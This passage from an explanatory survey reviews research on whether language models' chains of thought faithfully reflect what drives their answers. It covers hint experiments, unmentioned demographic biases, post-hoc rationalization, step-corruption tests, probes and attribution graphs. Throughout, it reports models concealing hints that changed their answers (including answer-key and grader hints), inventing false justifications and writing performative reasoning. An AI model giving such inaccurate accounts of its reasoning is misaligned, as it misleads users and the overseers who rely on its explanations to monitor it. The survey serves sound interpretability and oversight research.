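The most common test of faithfulness checks whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. The triangle problem with the false hint of 32 cm is an example. According to Zaman and Srivastava, most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful are based on this kind of test.

### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on multiple-choice questions with four options:

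1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random. Ask the question again with a hint towards that option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint as a factor in the answer.

The result is a conditional rate:

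admission rate = P(the text admits the hint | the answer moved to the hinted option).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and hints change 200 of its answers. If it acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, its admission rate is 25%. The other 800 cases don't count because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

Admission rates cover only the cases where a model followed a hint, so they don't show how often it leaves out an influence overall. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar admission rates (75% and 73%), but R1 followed hints about twice as often. As a result, R1 followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 300 of 2,490 hinted questions, compared with about 150 for MiniMax.

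A changed answer is also imperfect evidence that the hint changed it, because answers can vary between runs. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a stricter design. The researchers used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right answer after seeing a clue, it almost certainly got the answer from the clue.

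### Results from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts towards an answer, for example by attributing it to an authority or by giving worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. According to Young, these features systematically changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks but did not appear in the chains of thought.

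Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both did so more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, their counterparts without reasoning training, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were probably not leaving it out for brevity.

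Young's 2026 study tested twelve open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions about general knowledge and graduate-level science. Across 41,832 runs, hints in the text changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the models' size.

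The table gives the rates for each kind of hint, first as judged by Claude and then by a combination of keyword search and three other models.

| What the hint said | Answers changed | Admitted (Claude) | Admitted (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
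| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An unauthorized look at the answer key showed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young had expected models to be least open about the tags and the grader. By Claude's judgement, they were least open about deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, and that admitting deference may conflict with their training to reason independently. Young doesn't test this explanation, and the wording of the hints could also matter. The hint about the answer key, for instance, included an explicit instruction to use the information.

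DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate in this study, 74.8%, is nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different, and the model may have changed between the studies. The rate may also depend on whether the hint is right. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Young used only wrong hints, so the study's rates may overstate how often models acknowledge helpful ones.

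Frontier models are harder to test this way because they often ignore the hints. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special prompting, ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, and Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still change some answers to match a wrong hint. But researchers see only summaries of these models' chains of thought, and a summary may leave out a hint that the original mentioned.

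### What counts as an admission?

The two sets of rates in the table come from the same texts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of grading all 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall admission rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also examined the cases where the search found nothing, the rate rose to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was given as a reason for the answer and not just mentioned in passing.

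The two methods disagree mostly over whether mentioning a hint counts as admitting reliance on it. For the professor hint, only the keyword-and-panel method counted 883 cases as admissions, and only Claude counted 2 others. A model might write that a professor favours option B, write that it will work the problem out itself, and then argue for B. A keyword search would count this as an admission, although the text presents the answer as independent of the professor.

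The choice of grader can reverse comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the keyword-and-panel method but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Comparing admission rates from studies that used different graders is therefore unsafe.

High agreement with human labels does not guarantee a good grader either. In their own hint experiments, Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as a judge, and it agreed with their labels 80% of the time. Yet only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Agreement could still be high because most chains did not mention the hint. The researchers repeated two of their main analyses using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

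Even by Young's most generous grading method, 1,791 changed answers came with no acknowledgement of the hint. Models therefore do sometimes omit hints that changed their answers, although the dispute over grading makes the exact rate uncertain.

### Silence and concealment

A model may leave a hint out of its answer without trying to hide it. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression. But final answers are usually short, and someone who asks a chemistry question may want the argument for an option rather than an account of how the model chose it. To show concealment, researchers would need evidence about why the model left the hint out, and counting omissions can't provide that. The gap still matters to users who see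 only the final answer.

If chains of thought that omit the hint are merely incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, a model given more chances to explain itself should often mention the hint. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that switched to the hinted answer would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, but below 0.5 for two small Llama models. When the answer was hidden in tags or marked by black squares, extra responses made almost no difference to this chance for any of the three models.

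These results show that a model can mention the professor, but they are weak evidence that its chains of thought are harmless when they omit the professor. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user normally sees one response, so the single-response rate is the relevant one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if the mentions were random, the rates should have grown similarly for every kind of hint. But the rate would also barely grow for a hint that models mention once in a thousand responses.

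Their other argument is that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought. They took a chain that a model had written after seeing a hint, placed it after the original question without the hint, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the probability rose in all three small models, even though the chains did not mention the professor. So the hint had changed which arguments the models wrote, and those arguments affected the answer. But someone who read the arguments wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion had shaped them.

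METR objects that most hints are too easy. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it within a single forward pass, without writing anything about it. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a program's revision history that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, all from 2025, and measured how well each could solve a clue without a chain of thought.

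The models did not reliably state that they had used a clue, even when the clue was hard. METR also tried a looser standard, which a chain of thought could meet by showing every major step from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 responses where the model needed written steps to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. It cautions that its prompt pushed models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

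A model can meet the relaxed standard without giving a true account of its reasons. In METR's example, a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This meets the standard because the steps are visible, even though the dream story is false.

A careful reader can also detect that a model used a clue its chain of thought omits, because the chain may contain no working that could have led to the answer. METR gave a second model only the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and asked it to decide whether the first model had used a clue. The second model detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue had been used, and about 99% even for the easiest clues. It correctly identified 96.2% of the cases without one.

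Despite these objections, an account that leaves out the factor that decided the answer is incomplete. A reader who knows only the chemistry in a model's chain of thought will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the professor's remark.

### Social attributes and medical details

Planted hints are artificial, but ordinary details in a question can also influence a model's answer without the model mentioning them. In the bake-sale question from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that it was undetermined whether the rich man or the low-income man was incompetent, and said that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. His behaviour was just as ambiguous as before, so the references to wealth must have contributed to the models'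 caution.

The GPT models also had a bias that their explanations didn't mention, though it wasn't the expected one. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. In both tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the matter was undetermined.

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the researchers removed details about the patient. One question is about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists that she is fat. Removing her mental state on arrival changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers the most, with a causal effect of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned her mental state. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The overall faithfulness scores on these questions were 0.50 for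 GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude, all with wide intervals. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences without deciding in advance what they might be. A language model read a few job, loan or university applications and proposed factors that might matter. The researchers created two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and tested whether the models' decisions changed. They reported a factor as unmentioned if models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

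The tests covered seven models, mostly from 2025. In hiring, five models favoured women by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing gender. Some models also favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, fluent English or a formal tone, depending on the task. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

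These average effects can't show that religion decided any particular application, since a decision may flip for incidental reasons. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single effect, because every detected gender bias favoured women and every detected racial bias favoured minorities. Someone in Herbert's position could not rule out such an influence just because the explanation cites only April's qualifications.

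### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used prompts with nothing planted in them. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, on the correct grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it also answered no 126 times out of 200. One of those responses gave the reason that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

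The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. Among 15 models from 2024 and 2025, the rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Claude's 0.04% is a share of all pairs, while its 25% admission rate in the hint experiment covers only answers that a hint had changed. The two figures are compatible because a model that rarely has such a leaning can still be poor at reporting other influences.

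The cause of the contradictions is also less clear, because the researchers did not plant it. The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and its answer might then really depend on the facts it states. However, the researchers found that activations partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the chain of thought began. The switch in Gemini's argument is also hard to explain by recall alone. The evidence favours rationalization in at least some cases, but it is less direct than in the hint experiment.

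### When a model does admit an influence

The hint experiment can't detect false admissions, because it counts only answers that a hint changed. A model that blamed the professor for every answer would get a perfect score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore trained models both to admit an influence when a cue changed the answer and not to claim one when it didn't. They measured success by having another model read the chain of thought and judge whether the cue had mattered:

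G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of unaffected answers correctly cleared).

If a model claimed an influence every time and its reader believed it, the second share would be zero, and so would the score. Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Qwen3-235B also improved. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but training improved them more.

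The improvement did not extend to cues that counted against an option instead of in favor of one. This suggests that the models learned to report a familiar kind of influence rather than whatever had influenced them. A high admission rate after such training would therefore be weak evidence that the models report unfamiliar influences.

Models can also mention a factor while denying that it mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it sometimes mentioned a person's background and called it irrelevant. The study counts such a remark as a mention, so if the background did affect Grok's decision, it would not appear among the model's unmentioned biases.

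A model can correctly say that a hint influenced its answer and still give other reasons that didn't. Suppose it writes that the professor's opinion influenced it, and adds a page of chemistry in favour of the same option. The hint experiment can confirm the statement about the professor, but the chemistry may have had no effect on the answer.

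## Do the written steps produce the answer or defend one already reached?

Suppose a model picks option B and writes a page of chemistry in its favour. The chemistry may have led it to B, or the model may have settled on B before writing any of it. *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) compares the second case to a person who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 and writes out the working because someone asked for it. The working is correct and supports the answer, but the person would have given the same answer without it. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

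### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four tests that later researchers still use. The researchers tried them on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its chain of thought, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and reached 7.2%, which was one of the options.

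- **Truncation:** the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- **Inserted error:** another model put a mistake into one sentence, such as 20% for 24%, and the original model continued from there. In this case it reached 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.
- **Paraphrase:** another model reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model completed it.
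- **Filler text:** rows of dots replaced the whole chain.

The effects of truncating the chain or inserting errors into it varied widely by task. The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A model can also use its steps while gaining little accuracy from them. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain improved accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra.

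Paraphrasing the steps barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the useful information was in their meaning rather than hidden in their wording. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a chain did not come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain, according to Quanta Magazine. The two results seem to conflict, but they may describe different conditions, since Lanham and colleagues suspected that long rows of dots were unlike anything in their model's training. The later study shows that a model can do useful computation while producing meaningless text, but it does not show that models usually do so.

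Zaman and Srivastava count a chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same when dots replace it. In the inserted-error test, an unchanged answer likewise counts as evidence that the model didn't use its chain. But the model might instead have found the error and fixed it.

### What happens when one number changes

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, examined this possibility in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose the addition of two three-digit numbers because the model might or might not need written steps for it. They turned the model's usual working into a template and used it to produce 256 chains that differed only in their numbers. The chain for 111 + 435 splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and adds them to 111 one at a time: "111 + 400 = 511", "511 + 30 = 541", "541 + 5 = 546". It then gives 546 as the sum.

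In a simple form of interchange intervention, the researchers changed one number and looked at what the model wrote next. For example, if they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that uses this number should write 641 instead of 541. On average across five steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

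Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had reached its answer independently of the chain. This seems too strong, because the chain still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have recalculated 546.

Their appendix describes a test on a chain in which the number 511 appears twice. When the researchers changed only the first 511, the model followed the change 9.4% of the time. When they changed only the second, it did so 21.1% of the time. When they changed both, it followed them every time, even though the chain now contained the false statement that 111 + 400 is 611. The model's reply to the user showed the same pattern. The chain states the final sum twice more before the reply. Changing only the last of these statements never affected the reply, but changing both affected it 99.2% of the time. The model therefore relied heavily on the written numbers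 as long as they agreed with each other.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered each of the 256 chains at 12 places and let the model continue freely after each alteration, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled 60 of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled them all. The continuations fell into four kinds.

| What the model did | Example | Share of 60 (people) | Share of 3,072 (Claude) |
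|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: pointed out the error and fixed it | 112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carried the error through to a wrong answer | 352 + 70 = 822, 822 + 5 = 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added a needless step that brought the sum back | 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: calculated with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 598 + 3 = 601. So the sum is 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

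Recovery and override look like rationalization. Nobody would normally add 175 by adding 500 and subtracting 325, and a model that writes 601 and then answers 901 must have got 901 from somewhere other than its written steps. Together the two made up 23.3% of the continuations that people labelled and 21.7% of those that Claude labelled.

Corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have checked 112 + 100 and found that it is not 812. Or it may have already computed the final sum and rejected 812 because it did not lead to that sum.

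The results also show a problem with the inserted-error test. Correction and follow-through both suggest that the model uses its written steps, but a correction ends at the original answer, so the test would count most corrections as signs that the model ignored those steps. Since corrections were by far the most common response here, this could badly distort the test's results.

### A test that changes what it tests

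Kang and colleagues suspected a related problem in their own first experiment. The model might normally use each step and turn to another source only when a number looks wrong. Similarly, an accountant who usually copies the balance from the line above may go back to the receipts if that balance is obviously wrong, but this would not show that she usually ignores the line above.

The researchers concentrated on the step from 511 + 30 to 541. They left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the number 511, one layer at a time. When they replaced activations in the earliest layers, the model mostly wrote the original result. In the middle layers, from about the 5th to the 19th, it mostly wrote the altered result, and in later layers it went back to the original. The early layers probably compare the number with the rest of the chain, so a replacement made after this comparison goes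 undetected. By the last layers, the model has already computed the result.

In the next experiment, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unaltered additions. They then forced the model to use these patterns while it processed a chain with an altered number. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change.

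Forcing any fixed pattern on the model might have disrupted it, so the researchers repeated the experiment with patterns from additions that did contain an altered number. The rate was then only 14.7%, so the increase to 73.3% seems to come from where the ordinary patterns directed the model's attention. The model apparently shifts its attention away from a number that is out of place.

These experiments suggest that changing a step can stop the model from using it. This problem is worse than ordinary redundancy, in which all the parts contribute from the start, because here a backup contributes only when another part is removed.

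The 73.3% figure may not be the true rate at which the model uses the step, since fixing its attention is also an intervention. The effect was clearest at this step. When the model had to copy the final sum, ordinary attention patterns made it follow the altered number less often. With other prompts, and in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the model followed most steps either almost always or almost never. Kang and colleagues studied only simple addition, but their argument applies to any test that corrupts a step and treats an unchanged answer as proof that the step did nothing.

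### When the answer takes shape

Another approach is to look for when the answer appears in the activations, without changing the chain of thought. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the values of A and B from the activations at each layer and position.

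Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe could identify the value of A in only 18% of problems and the value of B in about half. During the chain, the probes identified both values at least 97% of the time, and their accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable not needed for the answer, the probes never identified its value reliably, so the model probably did not compute it.

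The researchers also swapped activations between problems. Swapping activations in the chain could change the final answer, but swapping them in the question could not once the chain was complete. This is good evidence that the models worked out the answer as they wrote, at least for single-digit arithmetic in a fixed format.

Yes-or-no questions leave more room for an early leaning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to look for one at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model has written anything. Researchers average the activations for questions that the model later answers yes, and subtract the average for those it answers no. They then measure how closely the activations for a new question point in the resulting direction. If this predicts the answer, the model had at least a leaning towards it. That would not show that the written steps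 were useless, since the model might still need them to confirm the answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried three ways of predicting the final answer at each point in the chains of thought of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They applied a probe to the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict the answer from only the text written so far.

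On general exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while Gemini could not predict the answer until later. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option over 90% confidence before the chain began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning.

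On graduate-level science questions, all three predictions began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and Gemini's, where 0 means the two improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's chains seemed partly performative even on hard questions.

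Boppana and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1 changed course, reconsidered or announced a realization on the recall questions. These remarks were about twice as common, per step, in chains where the probe was not highly confident throughout. The researchers conclude that the remarks usually reflect real uncertainty. But a fair number also appeared in chains where the probe was highly confident throughout, and the researchers found no consistent link between the timing of the remarks and changes in the probe's prediction.

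Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked three models for an answer after every sentence of their chains of thought. They left out questions a model could answer correctly without a chain. Even so, the models often settled on an answer well before they stopped writing. On mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, typically by 4.6 times as much as in the next largest jump. The jump came after 43–68% of the chain in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task, and after only 13–23% in a Gemma model.

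Before the jump, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes favoured one or more other answers with high confidence and then dropped them, which suggests that the early steps helped produce the final answer. After the jump, the model often hedged or rechecked its answer without changing it. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps "epiphenomenal", a philosophical term for effects that have no effects of their own.

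Rechecking may be a real check even when it leaves the answer unchanged, because it could have changed the answer if the first working had been wrong. To show that a check is only for display, researchers have to introduce an error and see whether the model catches it. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the original answer survived 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. But the later changes left the earlier working intact, so the model could still read the answer there.

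An early leaning can also influence the steps that produce the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated the initial beliefs of three small models from the probabilities they gave to each option without a chain of thought. When Mistral-7B had a strong belief about a commonsense question, it wrote shorter chains with more support for its preferred option and less argument against the others, and it usually kept its answer. Such a chain is a defence of an answer the model already favoured, but it could still contribute to the final choice.

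### Which steps matter, and can a reader tell?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored the steps in chains individually. They made small changes to the numbers in a step and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If P is the probability of the original answer, the score is

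TTS = ½ ( |P(step intact) − P(step altered)| with earlier steps intact + |P(step intact) − P(step altered)| with earlier steps altered ).

The true-thinking score (TTS) averages how much altering a step lowers the probability of the answer when the earlier steps are intact and when they are not. Suppose the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.94 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. This step hardly matters when the earlier steps are intact, but it helps when they are not.

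In one example, a model's chain of thought contained altered numbers followed by a correct self-check. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. In another example, the model used the check and recovered. So some self-checks affect the answer and others are only for display, though the two kinds can look much the same.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a far larger model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Kang and colleagues' findings suggest that some of these scores are too low, because a model may work around this kind of numerical error. But when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron's accuracy hardly fell, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

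Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided altering the text at all. They had small Qwen models complete a chain many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. The importance of the step is

A = P(original answer | chain up to and including the step) − P(original answer | chain before the step).

In one chain about a geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look like ordinary self-checking. It first wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, which had no effect on the probability. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

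This measure can miss necessary steps because it tracks how much a step changed the model's likely answer, which is not quite the same as whether the model used the step. If the model would almost always write a certain step next, nearly all the completions from just before it will include it, so its measured importance will be close to zero even if the answer depends on it.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for this task helped considerably on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a correct one. The study did not test human readers, but if they have similar trouble, reviewers who concentrate on the steps that look decisive will often choose the wrong ones.

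### Do the steps have a dependable meaning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks people should stop reading a model's written steps as reasoning. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that writing the steps helps models reach correct answers, but they deny that users can rely on the steps to mean what they appear to mean or to lead logically to the answer. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares the steps to words that people mumble to jog their memory, where it hardly matters what the words are.

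The main evidence comes from experiments with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through a 30 by 30 grid. The training examples included a record of each step taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. Unlike ordinary prose, these records have an exact meaning, so a program can check whether each step is valid.

Models trained on correct records often found a correct path through a maze after writing an invalid record. Kambhampati and colleagues also trained models on records swapped between mazes, so each record was unrelated to its maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Accuracy dropped when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The researchers suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the text, regardless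 of what it means. They report similar results after further training Llama and Qwen models on incorrect steps for answering questions.

They also warn that readable steps can mislead people. In one of their studies, participants who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the model's steps or a summary of them, whether or not the answer was correct.

The maze experiments show that a model can learn to write irrelevant steps and still answer well. But a model trained on irrelevant steps would probably learn to ignore their content, so its behaviour is weak evidence about models whose training text contains mostly relevant steps. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of 511, the model followed the change every time, which would be hard to explain if the numbers did not matter. Lanham and colleagues' model gained nothing from dots, but it gained almost as much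 from a paraphrase of the chain as from the original. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text may sometimes make sense to people, but they expect this to become less common as developers train models more heavily on whether their final answers are correct. Lanham and colleagues' model did not have this kind of training.

Others object that findings about small or old models may not apply to the best current ones. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted this for negative findings about what models can do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that a well-known set of failures reported by Apple came from a quirk of training that has not affected models since GPT-5.5. His reply concerns whether models can solve problems, not whether they use the steps they write.

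The objection has some force against the maze experiments, whose models had only half a billion parameters. It is weaker against the evidence that models write steps they do not need, because that evidence includes large models. About a third of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, had almost no measurable effect, and Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning in the full DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the leading closed models because the companies that make them do not release the raw chains.

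### Whether hard problems force a model to use its steps

The other reply to Kambhampati is that a model may have to use its written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model must write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation. This predicts that models will rely on the steps they write for hard problems but not on those they write for easy ones.

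Several studies support the prediction. Lanham and colleagues gave models sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and the chain changed the answer more often when there were more numbers. Boppana and colleagues found much less performative reasoning on graduate science than on recall. In Du and colleagues' experiments, nearly every chain on hard competition mathematics had at least one step that clearly changed the model's chances of reaching its answer, while chains on school mathematics had such steps less often. In METR's experiments with clues, models that needed written steps to use a clue almost always showed those steps.

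Scalena and colleagues disagree about how much difficulty matters, because they found that the point at which a model settled on its answer depended more on the model than on the task. However, they had excluded questions that a model could answer without a chain of thought, where Boppana and colleagues would expect the most steps written for display. Their result suggests that even on problems that require a chain, models differ greatly in how much they write after settling on an answer. Kang and colleagues add that a hard problem consists of easier steps, so a model could still rationalize some of these.

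A problem's difficulty also depends on the model. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions, writing out a chain of reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of one with 175 billion. Boppana and colleagues found that larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 had more of the answer available at the start. As models improve, they will probably need written steps for fewer of the problems that people now give them.

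Even when a model must use its written steps, a reader may misunderstand them, as with the altered list of Catalan numbers. Paraphrasing the steps is therefore a useful addition to the tests of difficulty. If a model depends on its steps and does equally well when someone else rewords them, it is probably using information that a reader could also find there.

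## What do a model's internal computations show that its explanation leaves out?

When GPT-OSS-20B wrote that a running total was 601 and then gave the sum as 901, Kang and colleagues could not tell where the 901 came from. To find out where such an answer comes from, researchers have to trace the computation inside the network. Anthropic researchers have published two ways of doing this for Claude models. One produces a diagram of the internal steps behind a single word of output, and the other turns activations into English.

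### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons make poor units for such a diagram because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using different units, penalising it for errors and for using many units at once. These units, called features, often respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.

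Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to read than the original but not identical. For a small test model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for what the features don't reproduce and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may reach it by different steps.

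An attribution graph is a map of the corrected version at work. Its nodes are active features, tokens of the prompt, correction terms and possible outputs. An arrow between two nodes, called an edge, is an estimate of how much the first influences the second. For a feature s and a later feature t, the estimate is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

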